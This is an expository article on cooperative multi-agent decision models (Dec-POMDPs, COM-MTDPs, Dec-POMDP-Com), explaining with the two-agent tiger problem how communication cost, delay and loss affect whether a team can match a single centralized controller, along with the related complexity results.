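# Communication bandwidth and whether cooperative teams of agents act as one optimizer

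## Background: what a team knows and what a single controller would know

In decision theory, a team is a group of agents that receive the same reward and have no private goals. Its members may still have different information. *A Concise Introduction to Decentralized POMDPs* (Oliehoek and Amato, 2016) describes two robots that clear rubbish from an office. One finds a large bin full and the other finds a small bin empty, but neither learns what the other has found, and carrying a large bin takes two robots. The robots could message each other constantly, but that would clog the office's wireless network and waste energy. A single controller that received every sensor reading and steered every robot would know the state of both bins and could send both robots to the large one. Researchers in economics, control theory and artificial intelligence have studied how close a team can come to such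 a controller and how much its members must communicate to do so.

The economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner posed the problem for human organizations, in which people who share an aim must each decide with partial information. They developed their theory of teams in papers from 1955 and 1962 and a joint book from 1972, well before anyone applied it to software agents.

### The tiger problem

One small game can introduce all the models. Nair, Tambe and colleagues (2003), in *Taming Decentralized POMDPs*, adapted a familiar single-agent puzzle for two agents, and researchers have used their version as a benchmark ever since. Two agents stand in a corridor with two doors. A tiger is behind one door and a treasure is behind the other, with each arrangement equally likely. At every step, each agent opens the left door, opens the right door, or listens.

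If both listen, the tiger stays where it is and each agent hears it on the correct side with probability 0.85, independently of the other. If either agent opens a door, the game puts the tiger behind a door at random and both agents hear a meaningless noise. An agent that was listening while its partner opened a door cannot tell that this has happened, so neither can signal to the other through its actions. The team receives one common reward at each step:

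| What the two agents do | Reward to the team |
|---|---|
| Both listen | −2 |
| Both open the treasure door | +20 |
| Both open the tiger's door | −50 |
| They open different doors | −100 |
| One listens, the other opens the treasure door | +9 |
| One listens, the other opens the tiger's door | −101 |

Listening costs 1 per agent, a lone opener gains 10 or loses 100, and meeting the tiger together hurts only half as much as meeting it alone. Nair and colleagues and Oliehoek and Amato print the same rewards and the same hearing accuracy. (An appendix to Al-Husseini, Kochenderfer and Wray (2026), *A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control*, repeats the rewards but puts the accuracy at 0.75. The benchmark's figure is 0.85.)

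### From one agent to several

The *state* of this game is everything about the world that affects what happens next, which here is the tiger's position. An agent's *observation* is what it hears. If a single agent could see the state, its problem would be a Markov decision process, or MDP. It would choose an action, and the state would change with probabilities that depend only on the present state and that action, so the agent could forget the past.

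An agent that only hears noises through a door faces a *partially observable* Markov decision process (POMDP). It has to keep a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible state, and update it by Bayes' rule after every observation. After the agent hears one noise from the left, its belief that the tiger is on the left rises from 0.5 to 0.85. The belief captures everything in the agent's past that matters for choosing actions, so a plan for a POMDP can be a rule that maps beliefs to actions.

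Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2000), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, extended this to several agents, each of which receives its own observations and acts on them alone. They named the result a decentralized POMDP, or Dec-POMDP. In Oliehoek and Amato's version it is a tuple of nine parts (with Ω in place of their second O, to keep the symbols distinct):

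M = ⟨D, S, A, T, Ω, O, R, h, b₀⟩

| Part | Meaning | In the tiger problem |
|---|---|---|
| D | the agents | two |
| S | the states | tiger left, tiger right |
| A | the joint actions, one action per agent | 3 × 3 = 9 |
| T | the probability of each next state, given the state and the joint action | no change if both listen, otherwise one half each |
| Ω | the joint observations, one per agent | 2 × 2 = 4 |
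| O | the probability of each joint observation, given the joint action and the new state | each hearing correct with probability 0.85 if both listened, otherwise pure chance |
| R | the reward for each joint action in each state | the table of rewards |
| h | the horizon, or number of steps | 2 in the calculation that follows |
| b₀ | the probability of each state at the start | one half each |

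All the agents share one reward function R, which makes this a model of teams. The agents do not see the reward while they act. If they did, they could learn something about the state from it that they could not learn from their observations, and the model requires all information to come through the observations.

An agent's *history* is the sequence of its actions and observations, along with any messages if the agents can communicate. An agent's policy is a rule that gives an action for every history the agent might have, and a *joint policy* is a set of policies, one for each agent. The team's problem is to find the joint policy with the highest expected total reward over the h steps.

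A belief was enough for the single agent, but an agent in a team needs its history because it has to guess what its partner will do as well as where the tiger is, and the partner's action depends on what the partner heard. Oliehoek and Amato report that nobody knows a general way to compress an individual history into something like a belief without risking a worse plan. The number of plans therefore grows very fast. With two steps, each agent must choose a first move and a second move for each of the two things it might hear. With three possible moves, that makes 3³ = 27 policies per agent and 729 joint policies. A third step brings the number of joint policies to about 4.8 million.

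### Two steps without messages

If the agents cannot talk in the two-step game, opening a door on the first step is a bad choice. Even if both open the same door, the expected reward is ½ × 20 − ½ × 50 = −15, and the noise they hear afterwards is useless. So both listen first, for a reward of −2.

Each agent has now heard the tiger on one side and is 85 per cent sure of it. The obvious next move is to open the other door. Suppose both agents follow that rule, and consider an agent that heard the tiger on the left and so opens the right-hand door. Four things may be true:

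| Tiger | Partner heard it | Probability | What happens | Reward | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| left | left | 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225 | both open the treasure door | +20 | +14.45 |
| left | right | 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.1275 | different doors | −100 | −12.75 |
| right | left | 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225 | both open the tiger's door | −50 | −1.125 |
| right | right | 0.15 × 0.85 = 0.1275 | different doors | −100 | −12.75 |

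The contributions add up to −12.175, compared with −2 for listening again. Nearly all the loss comes from the two rows in which the agents open different doors, which together subtract 25.5 points. The case in which both agents are wrong about the tiger subtracts little more than one point.

More cautious rules do better, though still not well enough. If one agent always listens and the other opens a door on the strength of its own hearing, the second step is worth 0.85 × 9 − 0.15 × 101 = −7.5. If each agent opens the right-hand door after hearing the tiger on the left but listens again after hearing it on the right, the figure is about −5.8. After a first step of joint listening there are 81 possible pairs of second-step rules, and none of them beats −2. The best plan for the silent team is therefore to listen twice and never open a door:

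−2 − 2 = −4

The second listening is useless as information, since the game ends there. The agents do it only because every alternative is worse.

### The same two steps with pooled observations

Now let each agent tell the other what it heard before they make the second move. Their hearings agree if both are right or both are wrong, which has probability 0.7225 + 0.0225 = 0.745. When they agree, the probability that they are right is 0.7225 / 0.745, or about 0.97, and the team does best to open the other door together. When they disagree, which has probability 0.255, the two hearings cancel out and the belief falls back to one half. Opening the same door would then lose 15 on average, so both listen again. Term by term:

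| Part of the sum | Value |
|---|---|
| Both listen at the first step | −2 |
| Hearings agree and are right: 0.7225 × 20 | +14.45 |
| Hearings agree and are wrong: 0.0225 × (−50) | −1.125 |
| Hearings disagree, both listen: 0.255 × (−2) | −0.51 |
| Total | +10.815 |

Pooling the agents' information adds almost 15 points in a two-move game, and Al-Husseini and colleagues computed a larger gain over longer horizons.

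Spaan, Gordon and Vlassis (2006), in *Decentralized Planning under Uncertainty for Teams of Communicating Agents*, distinguish two things a message can convey: information about the state, and information about what the sender intends to do. In the tiger problem, those points can be roughly divided between the two. Suppose only one agent may speak, and it can send only the word "left" or "right". Its partner then does best to open the same door, even when its own hearing points to the other one. When the two hearings conflict, opening the same door loses 15 on average, listening while the speaker opens loses 46, and opening the opposite door loses 100. Both agents now act on the speaker's hearing, and the two steps are worth −2 + 0.85 × 20 − 0.15 × 50 = 7.5.

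One bit, sent one way, lifts the team from −4 to 7.5, which is more than three quarters of the gain from full pooling. All of this improvement comes from coordination, since the choice of door still rests on a single hearing that is right 85 per cent of the time. A second bit, sent the other way, adds the remaining 3.3 points because the agents then know more about the tiger and can hold back when their hearings conflict. These proportions are specific to this game, which heavily penalises opening different doors.

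### What changes in the model, and what does not

When agents pool all their observations, their problem becomes a multiagent POMDP, or MPOMDP. All nine parts of the tuple stay the same, including the doors, the noises and the rewards. Oliehoek and Amato conclude that the usual definition of a Dec-POMDP is incomplete because it leaves out what the agents can communicate, so they add a separate description of the agents. An agent in a Dec-POMDP receives only its own observations, while an agent in an MPOMDP also receives everyone else's immediately. Every agent in an MPOMDP can therefore compute the same *joint belief*, the probability of each state given all that the team has done and observed. A policy then maps joint beliefs to joint actions, and each agent carries out its own part.

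Control theorists call the specification of who knows what, and when, the *information structure* of a problem. Going from a Dec-POMDP to an MPOMDP changes the information structure but not the environment. This change requires *free communication*, which means that messages carry no penalty, arrive at once and without error, and can hold a sender's whole observation. Spaan and colleagues point out that, under this assumption, planning for the team reduces to planning for a single agent. In the two-step tiger game, an agent can share its observation in one bit, whereas robots with cameras would have to send each other video.

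Pooling everything the agents have observed does not usually reveal the state. After two conflicting observations, the tiger is equally likely to be behind either door, however freely the agents talk. In a multiagent Markov decision process (MMDP), by contrast, every agent knows the full state. Oliehoek and Amato suggest picturing it as an ordinary MDP run by a puppeteer who picks the joint action. In the tiger game, the puppeteer would have both agents open the treasure door at each step and collect 40. The Dec-MDP is an intermediate case, in which the joint observation always identifies the state but a single agent's observation may not. Robots that each know their own position exactly are an example, if positions are all that matters. Free communication turns a Dec-MDP into an MMDP, but it turns an ordinary Dec-POMDP only into an MPOMDP.

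A controller that sees every observation can never do worse than a silent team, because it can imitate the team by ignoring what the silent agents would not have known. For the same reason, a puppeteer who sees the state can never do worse than that controller. Oliehoek, Spaan and Vlassis (2008), in *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs*, prove that values like the controller's and the puppeteer's are upper bounds on what the decentralized team can attain. The *centralized value* is the best expected reward that one controller could attain if it received all the observations, and for the two-step tiger game it is 10.815. The puppeteer's 40 is the wrong benchmark for a team that talks, because the agents could not reach it with any amount of communication.

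### Three different claims

People who say that a team "acts as one agent" may mean any of three things, and the tiger problem is simple enough to show how they differ.

They may mean that the team performs as well as a single controller would. A team is *one optimizer in behaviour* if it attains the centralized value, regardless of what happens inside its members. The pair that pools its hearings does this, but the silent pair does not. Communication is not always necessary, though. If each agent could see the tiger for itself, a silent pair with a good plan would do as well as a single controller.

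A team can also be called *one optimizer in planning* if a single process selected the joint policy, even if the agents then act separately. This arrangement is standard in the literature on Dec-POMDPs. Bernstein and colleagues describe their subject as "centralized planning for distributed agents", and in the model that Nair and colleagues use, the agents know each other's policies during play but not each other's observations. A computer that searches all 729 joint policies and gives each silent agent its half of the best one has planned for the pair as a unit, though the pair still gets −4. A team can also act as a unit without a common planner. Two programmers who never meet could each write an agent that reports what it hears and then makes its part of the best joint move. In the two-step game, each situation has only one best joint move, so the two agents would coordinate and reach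 10.815.

The remaining possibility is that the members have a *shared goal*, which in these models means the same reward function. The silent agents share their goal perfectly, but this does not help them find the treasure. If the reward functions differ, Spaan and colleagues note, the model is a partially observable stochastic game rather than a Dec-POMDP. Oliehoek and Amato add that there is then no optimal joint policy, because the agents no longer agree on what "optimal" means, so the analyst has to look for an equilibrium instead. Yet a pair with different goals can behave exactly like the controller. If one agent earns a fixed wage for reporting what it hears and opening whichever door the other names, the two will collect 10.815 on average from the corridor, although only one of them cares about the treasure.

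## The proof that free communication turns a team into a single controller

In the two-step tiger game, agents that tell each other what they heard earn as much as a single controller would. Pynadath and Tambe (2002) proved in *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* that the same is true of every team problem in which messages are free. They wanted a way to check the theories of teamwork that designers of software agents were using. Joint intentions theory, for example, required team members to reach mutual belief at important moments but ignored any penalty for sending the necessary messages. They built a model for calculating whether a message is worth sending.

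### A model with separate rules for talking and acting

They called the model the communicative multiagent team decision problem, or COM-MTDP. It has the states, actions, observations and common reward of a Dec-POMDP, plus a set of possible messages for each agent. Each agent follows two rules: a message policy, which says what to send, and an action policy, which says what to do. A single step runs as follows:

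1. Each agent receives its own observation and adds it to its history.
2. Each agent applies its message policy to that history and sends a message to all the others.
3. Each agent receives everyone's messages and adds them to its history.
4. Each agent applies its action policy to the extended history and acts.
5. The team receives its reward and the world moves to a new state.

An agent therefore chooses its message before it has heard from the others in that step, and chooses its action afterwards. Messages change what the agents know but have no direct effect on the world. Pynadath and Tambe concede that this line is sometimes blurry in practice, and they draw it so that they can study the effect of talking by itself. They split the reward in the same way:

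R(state, joint action, joint message) = R_A(state, joint action) + R_Σ(state, joint message)

The message part, R_Σ, is never positive. Sending a message can cost the team something but cannot earn it anything directly, so a message is useful only if it leads to better actions later. Communication is free if R_Σ is zero for every message in every state. At the other extreme, the agents have no messages at all, or each message carries an infinite penalty. (Agents in such a team may still signal through their actions if their teammates can observe the effects. Pynadath and Tambe count this as no communication.)

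### Why telling everything is never worse

Suppose that messages are free and that each agent's message set includes everything it could observe. Each agent can then report every observation in full as soon as it arrives. Pynadath and Tambe's Theorem 2 states that full reporting, combined with the best action policy for a team that shares all its observations, does at least as well as any other combination of message and action policies, including those that use silence, partial reports, codes, orders or lies.

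They prove this by simulation. Take any rival plan, made up of a message policy and an action policy, and call its expected reward K. Under the rival plan, each agent would know its own observations and whatever its teammates chose to send. Under full reporting, each agent knows everything that anyone has observed. From this it can work out what it would have known under the rival plan:

- At the first step, the agent knows what each teammate observed. It also knows the rival message policy, so it can work out which message each teammate would have sent. Its own observation together with those messages is the history it would have had under the rival plan. It reconstructs each teammate's history in the same way.
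- At the next step, it adds each teammate's new observation to that teammate's reconstructed history and applies the rival message policy again. This gives the next round of messages.
- It continues up to the present, looks up what the rival action policy prescribes for its own reconstructed history, and does that.

Write o₀, …, o_t for the joint observations up to step t, and m_i(o₀, …, o_t) for the history that agent i reconstructs from them. If π′_i is the agent's rival action policy, its new one is

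π_i(o₀, …, o_t) = π′_i(m_i(o₀, …, o_t))

Whatever happens, every agent now acts as it would have under the rival plan. The world passes through the same states with the same probabilities, and the extra messages carry no penalty, so the team again earns K. The best action policy for a fully informed team therefore earns at least K. Since the rival plan could have been any plan, no plan beats full reporting.

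In the tiger game, for example, if both agents report, they can still earn the 7.5 that they earned when only one reported. The agent that reported before can ignore its partner's report, and both can open the door they would have opened before. Their best plan when both report earns 10.815.

Under the theorem, full reporting is never worse than saying less, but it is not necessarily better. The theorem also implies that agents need no separate messages about their plans. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2004) describes some messages that are not observations, namely commitments about what the sender will do, instructions to the receiver, and feedback that encourages or punishes. Such messages can be useful to agents that share only part of what they know. But agents that have the same history and know the joint policy can each work out what every teammate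 is about to do, so they would learn nothing new from being told.

### The team as a POMDP with one agent

Full reporting leaves every agent with the same history at the moment it acts. Pynadath and Tambe use this in their Theorem 3 to rewrite the team's problem as a POMDP for one agent:

| In the team's problem | In the single agent's problem |
|---|---|
| States | The same states |
| Joint actions | The agent's actions |
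| Joint observations | The agent's observations |
| Probabilities of states and observations | The same probabilities |
| Action part of the reward, R_A | The reward |
| Message part of the reward, R_Σ | Nothing, since it is always zero |

A policy for this POMDP assigns a joint action to every sequence of joint observations. Each member of the team has that sequence after the messages arrive, so it can look up the joint action and carry out its own part. If the sequence is "both heard the tiger on the left" and the policy assigns it the joint action "both open the right-hand door", each agent opens the right-hand door. Conversely, a single controller can do whatever a fully informed team can do. The best value the team can achieve is therefore the centralized value, and the team can behave as one optimizer.

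The common reward is a premise of this argument rather than a result, and the argument does not depend on who computed the policy.

The single agent may have a very large problem to solve. Ten agents with three actions each, for example, have 3¹⁰ = 59,049 joint actions. Treating the team as one agent leaves the problem the same size, because the original tables already had to list a probability and a reward for each joint action.

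### When the state stays hidden

Free communication turns a team problem into an MMDP only if the problem is a Dec-MDP, where the agents' pooled observations reveal the state. The result is often shortened to leave out this condition, but Goldman and Zilberstein include it. They conclude that the team faces an MMDP after assuming both that communication is free and that it "leads to full observability of the system state".

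Their own example shows how easily the condition can fail. Two robots on a grid must meet as quickly as possible. Each knows its own coordinates, cannot see the other, and sometimes fails to move when it tries to. If the state consists of the two positions, the robots know the whole state once they exchange coordinates, and free communication gives an MMDP. Now suppose the terrain also affects whether a move succeeds, and neither robot can sense it. The terrain is then part of the state, but neither robot can report it. They can infer something about it from failed moves but may remain uncertain, so free communication gives an MPOMDP instead.

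This affects what the best team does as well as how much reward it gets. A team that knows the state has no reason to spend a step gathering information, but a team in an MPOMDP may need to, as the tiger pair does when it listens. Even after both agents have listened twice and all four hearings agree, there is still about a 1 in 1,000 chance that the tiger is behind the other door.

### How much easier planning becomes

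Free messages also make the best plan easier to compute. To compare the difficulty of planning problems, complexity theorists turn them into questions with yes-or-no answers. Here the question is whether, for a given team problem, some joint policy earns at least a given amount over a given number of steps. Finding the best policy can be no easier than answering this. The classes that matter are these:

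- P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem's description.
- NP contains those for which a computer can check a correct guess in polynomial time.
- PSPACE contains those that need only a polynomial amount of memory, however long they take.
- EXP contains those that a computer can solve in exponential time.
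- NEXP contains those for which a computer can check a correct guess in exponential time. The guess itself may be exponentially long.

A problem is *complete* for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as everything else in it. For a single agent, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, had shown that planning is P-complete if the agent sees the state and PSPACE-complete if it sees only part of it. Pynadath and Tambe extended the classification to teams. Every entry in their table means "complete for this class":

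| | Every agent sees the state | Pooled observations reveal the state | Pooled observations may leave doubt | No agent observes anything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | P | NEXP | NEXP | NP |
| Messages at any price | P | NEXP | NEXP | NP |
| Free messages | P | P | PSPACE | NP |

The NEXP entries are based on a proof by Bernstein and colleagues that planning for agents that don't communicate is NEXP-hard even when there are only two.

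#### The tiling game behind the NEXP result

Bernstein and colleagues started from a tiling puzzle already known to be NEXP-complete. The puzzle gives a square board, a set of tile types, and rules about which types may lie side by side or one above the other, and it requires one particular type in the top left corner. The task is to decide whether any arrangement of tiles fills the board without breaking a rule. The puzzle is hard because its description can be much shorter than its solution. Twenty binary digits can specify a board more than a million squares wide, and a solution consists of a tile choice for each of about a trillion squares.

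They turned the puzzle into a game for two agents that cannot communicate. The game picks two squares at random and reveals one to each agent, digit by digit, which takes 80 steps for a board of that size. Each agent then names a tile type for its own square. If the two squares are the same, the answers must match. If they are neighbours, the answers must satisfy the rule for neighbours. If the first agent has the corner, it must name the corner tile. The team gets 0 if the answers pass these checks and −1 otherwise.

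An agent does not know which square its partner has, so its policy must assign a tile to every square it might receive, and this fills the whole board. To be certain of scoring 0, the two agents must fill the board identically and without breaking a rule. A joint policy with an expected reward of 0 therefore exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution, and anyone who could plan for the pair could solve the puzzle.

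If the agents could compare squares without penalty before answering, they would only need a pair of tiles that fits those two squares. Such a pair always exists, provided that some tile may go to the right of the corner tile and some tile may go below it. The agents could then score 0 every time, even on a board that nobody can fill. Communication would raise the team's reward on such a board, and the planning would no longer involve a trillion squares.

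Some of the state in this game is hidden from both agents, so the construction does not cover the case where pooled observations reveal the state. For three or more agents, Bernstein and colleagues handled that case by adding an agent that sees the whole state but has only one possible action and cannot speak. The pooled observations now reveal the whole state, but the other two agents gain nothing from this, so planning for them is as hard as before. The case of exactly two agents stayed open until 2002, when Bernstein and colleagues settled it with a more elaborate game. The agents in that game must also repeat their squares back digit by digit, and neither knows which of its own digits the game will check.

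If the mute observer could communicate for free, it could tell the others the state at every step, and the complexity of planning for the team would drop from NEXP to P, as the second column of the table shows. Pynadath and Tambe advise designers to consider adding agents that act as sensors, because planning becomes easier once pooled observations reveal the state. This advice depends on free or nearly free communication, because without messages the table's entry is NEXP whether or not the pooled observations reveal the state.

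#### Which differences are proven

Each class contains the one before it, in the order P, NP, PSPACE, EXP, NEXP. Mathematicians have proved that P is smaller than EXP, and therefore smaller than NEXP. Nobody has proved that any two of P, NP and PSPACE differ, or that EXP differs from NEXP, although most complexity theorists believe that P differs from NP and EXP from NEXP.

When pooled observations reveal the state, free communication provably makes the hardest cases easier, because it takes the problem from NEXP to P. When they may leave the state uncertain, it takes the problem from NEXP to PSPACE. Researchers believe this is also a real reduction, but no one has proved that the two classes differ. If EXP and NEXP differ, as expected, planning for silent teams takes more than exponential time in the worst case, whereas exact methods for a single-agent POMDP over a fixed number of steps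 need only exponential time. Settling for a nearly optimal plan would not avoid the problem. Goldman and Zilberstein cite a 2003 proof by Rabinovich and colleagues that even approximating the best plan for a silent team is as hard as NEXP when pooled observations reveal the state.

These complexity results concern worst cases. A computer can search the 729 joint policies of the two-step tiger game in an instant. Conversely, a problem in P may be too large to solve in practice, because the time grows with the number of states, and a world described by 20 yes-or-no features has more than a million states.

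The middle row of the table matches the top one because it includes teams for which the penalty for sending messages is too high to make communication worthwhile. A method that works for every possible penalty must also handle these teams, which are no better off than silent ones.

#### Where messages make no difference

In the outer columns of the table, messages change neither the entries nor the reward that the team can earn. If every agent sees the state, a report adds nothing to what its receivers know. Each agent can look at the state, find the joint action that the team's policy prescribes, and do its part without any messages.

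If no agent observes anything, no agent has anything to report, and the team can do no better than follow a fixed list of joint actions. The entry is NP because the list is short and a computer can quickly check how much reward it yields. *On the Complexity of Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes* proves that constructing even a very weak approximation to the best list is NP-hard.

Pynadath and Tambe point out that a designer could reduce the complexity of the team's planning problem from NEXP to NP by cutting off all the agents' sensors, but would expect the team to earn less. The two-step tiger game is an exception, because what the agents hear can increase their reward only if they can communicate. A pair that couldn't hear would still listen twice and get −4, the same as a pair that can hear but can't communicate.

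### What the proof assumes

The step from a team to a single controller depends on more than the price of messages:

| Assumption | Where the proof uses it |
|---|---|
| All agents receive the same reward | There is one quantity to maximize, so no agent can gain by misleading the others |
| All agents know the model, and know that the others know it | Every agent draws the same conclusions from the same history |
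| Perfect recall | Agents keep all past observations and messages, which they need for reconstructing histories |
| A message set at least as large as the observation set | Each agent can report its latest observation in full at every step |
| Instant, error-free delivery | All agents have the same history before they choose an action |
| An agreed joint policy | Each agent can rely on the others to carry out their parts of the same joint action |
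| Unlimited computation | The agents, or their designer, can find the best policy and follow it |

Pynadath and Tambe explicitly state the assumptions about reward, the shared model, recall, message sets and delivery. They also implicitly assume unlimited computation and agreement on a joint policy, because they ask which pair of policies is best for the team without considering how long the search would take or how the agents would settle on one pair.

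The delivery assumption requires each agent to receive the messages, know that its teammates have received them, know that they know this, and so on without end. Otherwise an agent might choose its part of a joint action without knowing whether its partner had the same history. Pynadath and Tambe suggest that changing the rule agents use to update their histories after receiving messages could represent noise or delay, but their proofs do not cover that case.

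Other assumptions can be relaxed somewhat. Perfect recall makes the simulation argument easier, but an agent carrying out the best policy can replace the full history with the joint belief, since that is all a single agent in a POMDP needs to act optimally. Messages also don't have to be strictly free. Pynadath and Tambe note that the reduction to a single agent holds wherever full reporting is the best message policy, and that some real settings may be close enough to free communication for the model to apply.

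## Models in which messages cost something, arrive late or get lost

Members of most real teams can communicate, but their messages use resources, take time or sometimes fail to arrive. Models of these cases keep the environment of a Dec-POMDP and change what the agents can tell each other.

### Putting a price on messages

Goldman and Zilberstein extend the Dec-POMDP with an alphabet of messages, Σ, and a function, C_Σ, that assigns a cost to each message. They call the result a Dec-POMDP-Com. The cost can represent bandwidth, the work of computing the message, or the risk of revealing something to a competitor. The alphabet includes a null message for sending nothing, which has zero cost. At each step the agents act, observe the result and send a message, which arrives immediately and intact.

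The model also needs a rule for assigning communication costs. Under one-way communication, each sender incurs the cost of its own message. Under joint exchange, all the agents share their observations as soon as one of them starts to communicate, and the team incurs a single cost. Goldman and Zilberstein mostly analyse joint exchange.

In this invented example, two robots have agreed to meet at a northern site. With probability 0.1, robot A finds its road north blocked. If A says nothing, it has to make a detour and the robots meet 10 minutes late. If A tells robot B, both can go to a southern site instead and meet only 2 minutes late. The team loses 1 point for each minute of delay and 3 points for each message.

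When A finds the road blocked, a message saves 8 points for a price of 3, so A should send it. When the road is open, B is already heading for the right place and a message would change nothing. The average losses are:

| A's rule | Delay | Messages | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never report | 0.1 × 10 = 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Always report | 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 | 3 | 3.2 |
| Report only a blocked road | 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 | 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 | 0.5 |

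If messages were free, the team would lose 0.2 points on average. The best rule loses 0.3 points more, all of it from the cost of messages. Under this rule, B can infer from A's silence that the road is open. If only B can start an exchange, it has to decide whether to ask without knowing whether the road is blocked. Asking would save 0.1 × 8 = 0.8 points on average but cost 3, so B should not ask.

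In general, an agent with history h should speak if

(expected reward after an exchange, given h) − (expected reward after silence, given h) > price

Both expectations cover the rest of the task and depend on what the other agents will conclude from silence. A planner therefore can't choose one agent's messages without considering the other agents' policies.

In the two-step tiger game, the best plan depends on c, the amount each message subtracts from the reward. An agent can report what it heard for an average penalty of only c/2 by sending a message when it hears the tiger on the left and staying silent when it hears it on the right.

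| Who reports | Expected reward | Best when c is |
|---|---|---|
| Both agents | 10.815 − c | below 6.63 |
| One agent | 7.5 − c/2 | between 6.63 and 23 |
| Neither agent | −4 | above 23 |

Goldman and Zilberstein also prove that if all messages cost the same and the agents' pooled observations reveal the state, agents never need to send anything except their latest observation. Exchanging observations gives every agent the whole state, and a shorter message would cost just as much. The result fails if some messages cost less than others. For example, robots that report their coordinates might do better to send only one coordinate, or their distance from a known landmark, if that costs less.

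If each message reduces the team's reward, planning is as hard in the worst case as it is for a team that cannot communicate, but it becomes easier when the agents affect each other less. Two robots on a grid have *independent transitions* if neither robot's actions affect where the other ends up, and *independent observations* if neither affects what the other senses. Their reward can still depend on both robots, as when they have to meet. If the pooled observations also reveal the state, an agent needs to remember only the state at the last exchange, its own current situation and the time. Goldman and Zilberstein show that planning is then NP-complete rather than NEXP-complete.

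### Working alone between exchanges

NP-complete problems can still be too hard to solve in practice, so Goldman and Zilberstein (2008), in *Communication-Based Decomposition Mechanisms for Decentralized MDPs*, split the team's problem into a series of single-agent problems. After the agents share their observations, both know the full state, and each receives an *option*, which is a plan for working alone that ends with a message. As soon as either agent communicates, both options end, and the agents share their observations again and receive new options. They call this model a decentralized semi-Markov decision process with communication (Dec-SMDP-Com), where "semi-Markov" means that the time between decisions can vary.

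When the agents choose options, they know everything that a single controller would know, so the problem is equivalent to an MMDP in which each action is a pair of options. Computers can solve MMDPs in polynomial time, but here the time is polynomial in the size of a list that includes every option, and that list is enormous. For two robots with six basic actions each and 100 possible locations, Goldman and Zilberstein calculate that one round of their general search could add 36 to the power 100^(T−1) nodes, where T is the number of steps. With only three steps, that is 36 to the power 10,000. They point out that this search is harder than the NP-complete problem it was meant to simplify.

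The method becomes practical when the designer supplies a list of local goals, such as places for a robot to reach or numbers of items for a machine to make. For each full state and time, the plan then assigns a goal to each of the two agents and sets the number of steps k they work before the next exchange. Each agent takes the best route to its own goal, which is an ordinary single-agent problem. A planner can find the best assignment in time polynomial in the number of states, provided that the agents' transitions and observations are independent and their pooled observations reveal the state. The result is the best plan of this kind, but a plan that isn't built from the listed goals may be better.

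Goldman and Zilberstein tested the method on two machines, one making boxes and the other making cereal to go in them. Both come in two types, and the team earns a point for each matching pair. Each machine pays 1 point per step to operate, and the run lasts ten steps. These are the average results when each machine succeeds 80 per cent of the time:

| Price of an exchange | Free exchange at every step | Paid exchange at every step | Planned exchanges |
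|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −11.0 | −12.0 | −12.4 |
| 1 | −11.0 | −21.0 | −17.9 |
| 10 | −11.0 | −111.0 | −81.8 |

Planned exchanges scored higher than constant ones at the two higher penalties for communicating. But the machines hardly needed to communicate. They started with eight bags of one type of cereal, so both could have worked on that type for all ten steps without an exchange. They would lose 20 points and produce about eight pairs, for a total of about −12. The score of −81.8 is too far below this to be the best result available, even to a planner limited to local goals.

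*Goal-oriented Dec-MDPs with Direct Communication*, by Goldman and Zilberstein, gives two polynomial-time methods for choosing when agents should communicate if a designer has already fixed how they will act. One is a short-sighted greedy method, and the other works backwards from the last step. Goldman and Zilberstein prove that the backward method finds the best timing for a class of problems they call monotonic.

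### Messages that arrive late

In models of delayed sharing, agents tell each other everything, but their messages arrive k steps late. As Al-Husseini and colleagues define it, an agent at step t knows its own actions and observations up to t, and everyone else's up to t − k. All the agents can therefore compute the same joint belief about where things stood k steps ago, but each also has private information about what has happened since. A delay of zero amounts to free communication, and a delay at least as long as the task amounts to no communication. A longer delay never helps, because agents with a shorter one could wait before using what they had received.

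Even one step of delay can make messages worthless. In the two-step tiger game, both agents listen and must then move. If each report arrives a step late, it arrives after the game has ended, and the team gets the same −4 as a silent pair. With a third step, the reports become useful:

| Reports arrive | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|
| Never | −4 | 5.2 |
| One step late | −4 | 8.8 |
| At once | 10.8 | 13.0 |

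In all the three-step cases, the agents do best to listen twice. Silent agents then open a door only if their own two hearings agree. Agents with a one-step delay know both first hearings and their own second hearing, but not their partner's second. If the first hearings point to the same door, both agents open the other one, whatever they heard the second time. Otherwise both listen again. An agent that acted on its own second hearing would risk opening a different door from its partner. Agents whose reports arrive at once can use all four hearings, and they open a door unless the evidence is tied.

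The proof for free communication requires every agent to have the same history before it acts. As Al-Husseini and colleagues put it, agents with a one-step delay know the latest joint action but not the latest joint observation. They still face a small team problem at every step, because each agent must act on an observation the others haven't received yet. The delay hurts the team more when the right action depends heavily on the newest observations. Robots mapping a building, for example, may lose little if their maps reach each other a second late.

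### Messages that may not arrive

The sender of a lost message may not know that it was lost. Computer scientists illustrate this with the *coordinated-attack problem*. Two generals camp on opposite sides of an enemy. They will win if they attack together, but a general who attacks alone will be destroyed. The first general decides whether to attack and can reach the second only by messengers, whom the enemy may capture.

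Suppose the first general sends an order to attack at dawn. She doesn't know whether it arrived, so she wants a confirmation. The second general sends one, but he doesn't know whether it arrived. With each further message, the receiver learns a little more, but the sender is unsure whether it arrived. The generals never reach *common knowledge* of the order, which would mean that both know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end.

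No exchange of messages can solve the problem. Suppose some rules guaranteed that the generals would always attack together or not at all, whatever the enemy captured, and that in one case they attack after a certain number of messages have arrived. If the enemy had captured the last of these messages and everything sent later, the sender of that last message would notice no difference and would still attack, so the guarantee would require the other general to attack too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier message in turn, so the generals would attack even if no messages were delivered. But then the second general would attack without having heard anything, so he would also attack on a day when the first general had decided against it, which breaks the guarantee.

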